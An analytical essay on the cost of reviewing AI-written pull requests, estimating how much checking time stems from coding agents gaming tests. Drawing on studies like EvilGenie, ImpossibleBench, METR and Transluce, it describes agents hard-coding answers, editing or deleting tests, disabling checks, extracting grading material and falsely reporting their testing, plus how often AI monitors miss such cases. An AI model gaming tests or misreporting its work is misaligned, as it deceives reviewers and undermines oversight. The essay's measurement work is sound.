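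A submitter who understands the code can explain what it is for, so the reviewer doesn't have to guess. But an agent can also write a convincing explanation, so reviewers need some way to tell whether the submitter understands the code. When judging a newcomer's AI pull request, 82% of participants gave a lot of weight to a professional response to their first comments, and only 23% to an active GitHub profile. Even a submitter who understands the code may have misread the issue, so the reviewer still has to test the code.

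#### People who use agents themselves

The person who launches an agent and the colleague who reviews its work may have very different views of the effort involved. *From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and 83% said that agents had reduced their workload. But 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they hadn't written, and 2% said that reviewing agents' code was generally not a challenge. Only 7% reviewed pull requests with a lot of AI code in roughly the same way as other pull requests.

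These answers are compatible. Suppose an agent saves a developer an hour of writing code but adds 20 minutes of checking. The developer gains 40 minutes, even if checking is harder than writing. If a colleague then spends 30 minutes reviewing the pull request instead of 20, the colleague loses 10 minutes and saves none elsewhere.

### Why polished code may be harder to review

Agarwal and colleagues tried to explain such differences by building a theory from what practitioners write about review. They took a random sample of 3,100 documents from 2025 and 2026 (1,837 Reddit threads and 1,263 web articles). Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled passages from these and attached a quotation to each label. The researchers then used the labels to draw, mostly by hand, a diagram of 26 factors and 67 links, where each link is a claim that one factor affects another.

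The diagram separates three qualities that people often group together as "good review". Depth is how much attention reviewers give a change, effectiveness is how well they catch problems, and efficiency is how quickly they catch them.

Most of the practitioners' accounts start with the amount of code to review. If agents produce more code and nobody adds reviewers, the existing reviewers can either skim each change or spend more of their day reviewing. Reviewers who skim miss bugs, and those who review for long hours get tired and become more likely to skim.

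Code can also have surface plausibility, the theory's term for looking clean and professional whether or not it is right. Patch (c), for example, replaces two searches with one neat pattern and arguably looks more polished than the correct patch (d). A reviewer who takes neatness as a sign of care may approve it without trying "45m", finishing the review faster only by checking less.

Lost intent, which Agarwal and colleagues call code opacity, leaves reviewers to work out the purpose of the code from the rest of the project. A colleague who wrote patch (c) could say whether they meant to reject "45m", but someone who submitted an agent's patch may not know. Working out the purpose is slow and tiring, and the reviewer may still have no clear standard to judge the code by. In a discussion collected in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026), someone who mentors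 newcomers said that patches used to reveal what a newcomer had misunderstood, but that AI now hides those gaps.

Skepticism is reviewers' main protection against accepting AI code just because it looks right. A reviewer who distrusts the code reads it more closely, which takes longer and catches more errors. One practitioner treats it like the work of a very confident junior developer who is only moderately competent. Reviewers become less skeptical when the code is polished and more skeptical after seeing an AI give different answers to the same request.

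On this theory, AI can make reviews either faster or slower, and a team's average review time could hide both effects. Suppose every review used to take 30 minutes. If half the reviewers now trust polished code and take 15 minutes, while the others distrust it and take 45, the average is still 30, even though the first group may be missing bugs and the second is spending 50% more time on each review.

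#### Is the theory right?

The theory summarizes practitioners' arguments, not measured effects. Agarwal and colleagues call it a proposed explanation and say that some of their sources may be AI-written. The sources also include vendors' articles and overrepresent vocal early adopters. A large sample doesn't fix these problems, because many people can repeat the same mistaken idea.

Some outside evidence supports parts of this account. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 51% of developers said it was difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code. In a laboratory experiment by Tang and colleagues, participants who knew that Copilot had written the code spent longer on it and fixed more bugs, which is consistent with the idea that people check code more carefully when they are skeptical of it.

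Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept small code revisions labelled as human or AI work. The label had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. So reviewers who say they distrust AI code may not check it any better, at least when the edits are small.

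### Complaints about low-quality contributions

Some of the angriest accounts concern "AI slop", low-quality content made with AI, usually in large amounts. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) analysed 1,154 posts found by searching Reddit and the technology forum Hacker News for "AI slop" in September 2025. A common complaint was that code took less time to write with AI but more time to review. One team reported getting 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers. At half an hour per request, each reviewer would spend two and a half hours a day on review.

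These posts show what people complain about but not how common the problems are. People who write "AI slop" have already decided the output is bad, and the researchers excluded one thread because it was about using AI successfully.

Even correct work can waste a reviewer's time. A follow-up paper, *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026), discusses AI-written reports that were repetitive and hundreds of lines long but identified real problems. Because the problems were real, Daniel Stenberg of the curl project doesn't consider the reports slop. The paper calls them slop because the extra text takes effort to read without helping anyone judge the finding. Stenberg's use of the word seems more natural, but the paper is right about the extra effort.

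#### What maintainers label as slop

Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop or something similar. They found 1,786 through July 2026. The monthly number rose from 62 in January to 335 in July, though some of the increase may have come from the word "slop" becoming popular.

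Only 76 of the 10,000 repositories had any of these pull requests, and two projects accounted for about 42% of the total. The count is a minimum because other projects may close such pull requests without using the word. Still, it suggests that the burden could be very uneven, with a few well-known projects receiving hundreds of these pull requests.

Most of the pull requests were small, with a median of 37 changed lines. They typically got one comment, and half of those closed without merging were closed within about six hours. Many probably took little time to review, though none of these figures measures reviewing time.

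Maintainers often didn't mention a fault in the code. They gave no reason for 439 of the 1,779 pull requests that were still available. (The paper says most had no stated reason, but this count is about a quarter.) They said 141 broke the project's AI policy and 117 just looked AI-generated. They said 64 didn't fix the underlying problem and 67 lacked evidence that anyone had checked the change. Rejecting code for looking AI-generated saves the maintainer a full review, but it hurts contributors whose code was good or written by a person.

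Afroz and colleagues found signs of wider pressure in 294 repositories. In 2025 the number of pull requests rose, while merge rates for one-time contributors fell 18% below what the researchers' model had predicted. The drop is consistent with the complaints about careless newcomers, but also with maintainers rejecting strangers more readily, including careful ones.

#### Reports of altered tests

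Few of these reviewers mention test gaming. None of the answers quoted in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* describes an agent weakening a test or hard-coding its expected result. The closest complaint is about tests that use invented data or always pass, but such tests could come from carelessness as easily as from gaming.

Rahman and colleagues asked what made AI pull requests harder to approve than human ones, and 158 participants described a difficulty. The most common difficulty, mentioned in 40.5% of these answers, was that the code missed something about the project or its requirements. About 29% mentioned code that looked right but was wrong, and 16% mentioned weak or misleading tests and explanations.

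Baltes and colleagues cite a discussion of agents that changed tests so that broken code would pass. Raskin and colleagues give two examples of pull requests that tampered with the checks to make the build pass. One edited the project's automated workflow, and the other removed its CI configuration.

These reports can't show how common gaming is, because Rahman and colleagues didn't ask about it directly and reviewers can only report the cases they noticed.

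### How far to trust what reviewers say

Reviewers may misjudge how much effort AI pull requests take, as the developers in METR's trial misjudged their own speed, or they may mistake unpleasant work for slow work. Their answers are therefore not a sound basis for estimating review time in minutes.

Survey answers about volume are more credible than answers about time saved, because people can count pull requests more easily than they can judge how long a task would have taken without AI. The reported increase in volume also agrees with the repository data from Afroz and colleagues. Respondents' comparisons between tasks are fairly credible too, as they were in METR's trial.

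People's predictions of what they would do are less reliable. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, only 13% said they would close a suspected drive-by pull request from a newcomer because it looked like unmodified AI output. More than half would ask the newcomer to show that they understood the change. Yet closing pull requests is the most common countermeasure in projects' AI policies, according to a study the researchers cite. Projects with such policies may have worse problems than most, but participants may also have described themselves as more patient than they are.

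In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, half the developers agreed that they sometimes approve agents' code without fully understanding it, because rewriting it would take too long. This admission is more convincing because it makes them look bad. They had little reason to exaggerate it, and some who do the same may not have wanted to admit it.

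## How much of the checking cost comes from test gaming

Reviewers rarely report test gaming, but they can only report the cases they notice. Researchers have looked for it directly in evaluations, records of real coding sessions and merged pull requests. On ordinary work, they mostly find it, or something close to it, in at most 2% of cases, but some models game the tests on more than half of the tasks that have no honest solution. Ending test gaming would probably save reviewers at most a tenth of their time, though this estimate depends partly on assumptions because nobody has timed the checks that guard against it.

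### Measurements from 2025

Researchers usually call gaming "reward hacking", but their definitions vary. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind the Qwen models, separates "test-oracle tampering" (changes to tests, expected outputs and skip markers) from "visible-test overfitting" (special-casing). Many evaluations also count it as reward hacking when an agent finds the answer somewhere instead of working it out.

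METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) defined reward hacking broadly, to include exploiting bugs in the scoring code and getting around the set-up of the task. OpenAI's o3 did this in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. In one run, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program found the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed, returned it, and disabled a step that the timing relied on.

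METR suspects that the rate of gaming was higher on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring function there, though the tasks may also have been harder. Similarly, an agent writing an ordinary pull request can usually read the tests.

However, visible tests alone don't seem to produce such high rates. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave three coding agents 154 hard problems from programming contests. Each agent could read and edit most of the tests and the script that ran them. To detect gaming, the researchers held back the remaining tests, used AI judges, checked for edited test files, and then reviewed suspicious solutions themselves. The table shows nine problems separately because their tests rejected some correct answers.

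| What the agent did | Codex with GPT-5 | Claude Code with Sonnet 4 | Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded answers, 145 fair problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Edited the tests, 145 fair problems | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Used a partial shortcut, 145 fair problems | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Hard-coded answers, 9 problems with faulty tests | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% |

Codex hard-coded answers to five problems in all, and four of them were among the nine with faulty tests.

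The measured rate of gaming can depend as much on how gaming is defined as on which model is tested. On the fair problems, Claude Code's rate is 2.1% if only hard-coded answers count, but about 23% if partial shortcuts count too. One such shortcut tries every possibility for small inputs and returns a fixed answer for large ones. Gabor and colleagues call these solutions misaligned but not reward hacking, because they could be the model's best effort at a problem it couldn't solve. That distinction seems fair, but a reviewer would send the code back in either case.

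An agent can also tamper with the tests and still write correct code. Gemini edited the test script once and deleted it six times, apparently to tidy up, and its solutions were correct each time. A reviewer would still have to find out why the tests were missing.

### Tasks with no honest solution

The highest rates of test gaming come from tasks that an agent can pass only by gaming. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took tasks from two existing benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. The "one-off" version changed a single expected value, so that a function that should return 2 had to return 3 to pass. The "conflicting" version added a check that contradicted an existing one. They told the agents to follow the written instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were wrong, so any pass counted as cheating.

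GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones. On one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench, the source of the contest problems in *EvilGenie*, it passed only 2.9%.

These rates show what a model does when honest work is certain to fail. On an ordinary task, an honest fix also passes, so the agent has less reason to look for another route. If *q* is the share of tasks whose tests no honest change can pass, *h* is the gaming rate on those tasks and *l* is the rate on all the others, the overall rate is

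*r* = *q*·*h* + (1 − *q*)·*l*

For Codex in *EvilGenie*, *q* is 9/154, *h* is 44.4% and *l* is 0.7%, which gives an overall rate of 3.2%. If every task in an evaluation is impossible, *q* is 1 and the evaluation measures only *h*.

Nobody knows *q* for everyday work. In SWE-bench Verified, Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks were invalid, for example because the tests demanded something the issue didn't mention. Suppose 5% of the changes a team requests come with a test that can be passed only by gaming it. If GPT-5's 54% gaming rate carried over, those tests would lead to gaming in 2.7% of all changes.

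That rate depends heavily on whether the agent can stop and ask for human help, and on how its instructions are worded. When agents could end a task this way, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, which would lower the 2.7% to about 0.5%. The option lowered Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less, and an agent that runs overnight may have nobody to ask. On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with loose instructions and 1% with the strictest.

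Although the agents broke their instructions, some of the "cheating" might be right in a real project, because an existing test sometimes records a rule that the person who wrote the issue forgot.

### Newer models

Models from 2026 still game impossible tasks. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the testing and safety report published with the model), reports that the model had a hacking rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems, or 20.0% when the prompt discouraged hacking. The older Claude Opus 4.6 had rates of 45.0% and 37.5%, so the improvement was larger with the extra instruction. These rates don't estimate how often models game tests in ordinary pull requests.

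In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) collected even higher figures from that year for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI. In one METR evaluation, Opus 4.6 tried to game the tests in about 80% of its runs on tasks from an early version of MirrorCode, often by trying to extract the grading material from the testing software. The figure includes every run in which it tried, whether or not it succeeded.

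Cursor, which makes a code editor, had an AI auditor examine 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro. The auditor judged that for 63% of the successful solutions, the model had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out. This makes the benchmark score misleading, but it would rarely add to a reviewer's work. A retrieved fix usually works, and most bugs in a live project don't have a published fix.

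It is also unclear whether more capable models game tests more or less often. Rogero notes that the rate rose with capability in *ImpossibleBench*, except among Claude models, but fell in *SpecBench* (2026). The results may differ because the benchmarks measure different behaviour. In *SpecBench*, agents build large programs, and the reward hacking comes from design failures, where features don't work together, rather than from tampering with tests. A code reviewer would count most of those failures as ordinary errors.

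### Rates in real coding sessions

Records of ordinary use are a better guide to what reviewers encounter. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 sessions from a public dataset and Transluce's own work. The study used an AI judge to identify "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakens or avoids a check on its work without the user's permission. The judge flagged severe cases in just under 2% of the public sessions. Almost half of these came from one user, so the rate for everyone else is probably closer to 1%.

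For a reviewer, this figure is both too broad and too narrow. It includes agents that merged code without the required approval, which has nothing to do with tests. But a case counts as severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. An agent that habitually skips the project's automatic checks and then opens a pull request wouldn't normally qualify, because the reviewer can still catch the problem.

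Transluce tried to separate gaming from legitimate test edits. Its judge classified each edit by whether the edited test could still catch the same faults. Adding a missing field to a test's sample data counted as repair, and deleting the assertion that had failed counted as gaming. In one session, an agent noted that it could fix the type errors in some test files, but it switched off type checking there because that was quicker. Many other cases stayed unclear. Agents often justified skipping a test by calling the failure old or unrelated, but they seldom checked whether it was.

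A smaller study, *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), examined 504 steps of work by four coding agents. The agents edited test files in 445 of the steps, as expected, because the tasks asked for new tests. They never added a marker to skip a test, and their code never passed the edited tests while failing the original ones. If the steps were independent, finding no cases in 504 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. The true rate could be somewhat higher, because the same four agents did all the work and the steps weren't fully independent.

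#### False reports of testing

Agents also misreport their checks without touching the tests. *AgentLens* (2026) found overstated or unverifiable claims about checking in 13 of 32 reviews of agents' work. Some agents reported success after a check failed, and others said a program compiled when they hadn't compiled it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* confirmed 13 cases in which an agent claimed more in its final message than its code did.

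The reviewer can't save time by relying on the agent's account of what it tested, which is a separate problem from test gaming. CI reduces this problem by running the project's tests again, but it doesn't help with claims about things it never checks, such as how a page looks in a browser.

Newer models may be better in this respect. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, describes a test in which models had to sum up a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6's summaries were dishonest 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5. Like the impossible tasks, this test was designed to elicit misbehaviour, so the improvement is more informative than either rate.

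### Test changes in merged pull requests

AI pull requests often change tests, but this alone is little evidence of gaming, since most of these changes are presumably what the project wanted. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor and colleagues (2026) found test changes in 49.6% of AI pull requests that changed other code. Hora and Robbes found that 23% of agents' commits added or modified test files, compared with 13% of other commits.

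Milanese and colleagues compared merged pull requests within Java projects, 18,375 with signs of agent involvement and 95,759 without. In a typical project, pull requests with agent involvement modified an existing test in about 5 to 8 fewer cases per hundred than human ones of the same size, and deleted one in about 1 to 4 fewer. If agents routinely got rid of inconvenient tests, we would expect them to modify and delete tests more often than people do.

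The researchers also found that 0.79% of the tests modified with an agent's help (458 tests) lost every explicit check on the result, compared with 0.49% of those that people modified alone. Most of the cases came from a few projects. Even if each of the 458 tests came from a different pull request, they would affect only 2.5% of the pull requests with agent involvement.

That comparison doesn't settle whether agents weaken tests more often than people. The researchers' model estimated that agents removed all of a test's checks much less often than people in a typical project, but more often in about a fifth of projects. Some of those checks may have been moved into helper functions rather than removed. The method also can't detect a change like patch (a) to `parse_duration`, because replacing 90 with 60 leaves the test with one assertion, just as a legitimate update would.

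None of these three studies assessed intent, and a deleted test alone is poor evidence of intent. Before coding agents existed, developers of six Java programs deleted failing tests more often than they repaired them, usually because the code under test no longer existed, according to research cited by Milanese and colleagues. Data on merged pull requests also leave out any tampering that a reviewer caught and rejected.

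### Three ways to count gaming's share

Even if we knew exactly how often agents game tests, we wouldn't know how much review time that gaming takes up. For example, an imaginary team might review 100 changes for 30 minutes each, or 3,000 minutes in total. Each review includes 3 minutes on the test diff and 10 minutes on probing how the code behaves. The agent gamed the tests in 4 of the changes, and another 16 contain ordinary errors.

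| What the team wants to know | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming's share of the faulty changes | 4 / (4 + 16) | 20% |
| Time saved if gaming ended and only the test-diff check could go | 3 / 30 | At most 10% |
| Share of time spent on checks that can catch gaming | (3 + 10) / 30 | 43% |

All three results describe the same team, so people who disagree about how much of the checking cost comes from gaming may be counting different things. The 43% overstates gaming's share, because the 10 minutes of probing also catch the 16 ordinary errors and would still be needed without gaming. The 10% comes closest to what the team would save if the model didn't game tests. It is a maximum because the team might keep part of the test-diff check to catch honest mistakes.

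A better model could also lower the 20% without lowering the 10%. If gaming fell from four changes in a hundred to one, its share of the faults would drop from 20% to about 6%. The team would still spend 300 minutes on test diffs, because it wouldn't know which change was gamed. It would save that time only once it trusted the agent enough to stop checking the diffs.

#### Measured values for the example

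Dipongkor and colleagues found that about half of AI pull requests that change code also change tests, and Milanese and colleagues found test changes in 60% of the ones they studied. When no test file has changed, a reviewer can see that from the file list in a few seconds. If the 3-minute check in the invented example applies to only 50 or 60 of the 100 changes, dropping it would save 5% or 6% of the time instead of 10%.

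There is no measured figure to replace the 3 minutes. The closest is the one minute in ten that GitHub's guide suggests for CI changes, which is also 10%. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026) found that AI pull requests with tests took longer to complete than those without. The ones with tests were also larger, so checking the tests can't account for all the extra time, and some of it was surely spent waiting.

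*EvilGenie* provides a small direct measurement of gaming's share of the faults. On the fair problems, the three agents produced about nine solutions that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Two used hard-coded answers, three were partial shortcuts and four were honest attempts. Gaming's share is 22% if only the hard-coded answers count, or 56% if the shortcuts count too. With only nine cases, the true share of hard-coded answers could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 60%, and contest problems differ from pull requests.

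### Why the share may be small

SWE-bench shows that agents can write plenty of wrong code that passes the tests without gaming them. Brand and Denain explain that the model receives only the project's code and the text of the issue, so it can't tailor its patch to the new tests used to check it. Wang, Pradel and Liu estimated that about 11% of the passing patches they studied were wrong, and most of those were probably ordinary errors. *ImpossibleBench* supports this reasoning, since hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero.

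Hidden tests don't rule out every kind of cheating. Gui points out that the creators of these tasks usually copy a project's whole repository and reset it to an earlier state, and an agent may be able to recover the real fix from that copy. But a recovered fix is normally correct, so this kind of cheating can't explain many of the wrong patches.

A bigger problem is that agents can usually read and edit the tests in a real project. The SWE-bench evidence therefore shows that many faults would remain even if agents stopped gaming the tests, but it can't show how common gaming is in pull requests.

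Reviewers' complaints also support this. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, reviewers most often said that AI code missed something about the project or its requirements. METR's maintainers rejected passing patches for faults in function or quality, although their form had no option for gaming. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) gives 14 reasons for rejecting agents' bug fixes. These concern incorrect code, CI problems, agents that failed to finish and fixes nobody needed. Farrag describes a study by Khelifi and colleagues in which most human interventions on AI pull requests gave guidance, such as explaining the project's conventions.

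These complaints are weak evidence of how many changes game the tests, because reviewers may miss a special case or call it incorrect code. They are better evidence of time spent, because people know when they have spent an afternoon explaining conventions or working through a queue. Even an agent that never games tests could cause both kinds of work.

### Why the share may be larger

#### Suspicion costs time on every change

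A reviewer who knows that agents sometimes game tests has to check every change, including those that aren't gamed. In the invented example, the team spends 75 minutes reviewing test diffs for every gamed change. If only one change in a hundred were gamed, it would spend 300 minutes for each one. An estimate that counts only the time spent on gamed changes will miss most of the checking time.

Test gaming may also slow the review beyond the test diff. A suspicious reviewer might read the code more slowly or recheck claims in the description. If that added 2 minutes to each of the team's reviews, ending gaming would save 5 minutes out of 30, or 17%. But reviewers would distrust AI code to some extent even if it never gamed a test. Khojah and colleagues found that participants looked longer at AI-labelled code in an experiment with no tests to game.

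Some of this work is also easy to automate. A project can run its original tests on the new code or stop agents from editing existing tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, making the tests read-only worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by changing them, but less well against models that also used special cases or other tricks. For those models, the reviewer still has to try new inputs, as they would to find ordinary errors.

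#### Gamed changes get past CI

CI stops many ordinary errors before a person sees them, but a change that games the tests passes. Test gaming should therefore make up a larger share of the faults that reach reviewers than of all the faults agents produce.

The results for *EvilGenie*'s fair problems fit this argument, though the numbers are tiny. Hard-coded answers made up about 2% of all wrong solutions (4 of 168), but 22% of the wrong solutions that passed the visible tests (2 of 9). Most of Claude Code's hard-coded solutions failed even the visible tests.

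A gamed change that passes CI can still be quick to review. METR found that most of the gaming it saw in 2025 was easy to spot at a glance in the code, and that the models often described their strategy openly. METR also warned that training models against the gaming developers can detect might teach them to hide it better. If that happens, the 3-minute check will catch less, and reviewers will have to rely more on probing.

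#### Nobody counts the cases they miss

METR used two detection methods on one set of runs. An AI monitor found four cases of test gaming, and a search for unusually high scores found three, including two that the monitor also found. If the two methods were independent, the usual estimate of the total would be 4 × 3 / 2, or six, so the monitor would have missed a third of the cases. It may have missed a larger share, because both methods could miss the same subtle cases.

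Monitors can do much worse than that. In *ImpossibleBench*, AI monitors caught only 42% to 65% of the cheating on tasks from SWE-bench. If Transluce's judge had missed the same share, the true rate in its public sessions would be about 3% to 5%, not just under 2%. That correction is speculative, since Transluce used a newer model and a more detailed procedure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar warning that observing no failures in safety tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

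Ordinary errors also go uncounted. Wang, Pradel and Liu counted a patch as wrong only when they were certain, and many bugs stay hidden until a customer finds them. Gaming's true share of the faults would be higher than its measured share only if people miss gaming more often than ordinary errors. That is plausible for code that special-cases the tests, since it is designed to pass them, but less plausible for altered tests, since the changes are visible in the diff.

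### What range the evidence allows

The rates from real sessions, with a generous allowance for missed cases, fall between 1 and 5 gamed changes per 100 that pass. If another 11 contain ordinary errors, as in the SWE-bench study by Wang, Pradel and Liu, gaming makes up between 8% and 31% of the functional faults. This is only a rough guide because it combines figures from different models and settings, but the 22% from *EvilGenie* also falls within that range.

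Gaming's share of the faults is much smaller if everything a maintainer objects to counts as a fault. METR's maintainers would have rejected about 61 of every 100 passing patches. Even if 5 gamed changes were added to those 61, gaming would account for less than 8% of the total.

If agents stopped gaming tests and reviewers came to trust that they had, reviewing time would most likely fall by about 5% to 10%. The saving would be smaller for a team that already reruns its old tests automatically, and could approach 20% for a team whose suspicion of gaming slows the rest of its reviews. A saving near 43% isn't realistic, because reviewers would have to stop probing code that still contained most of its faults.
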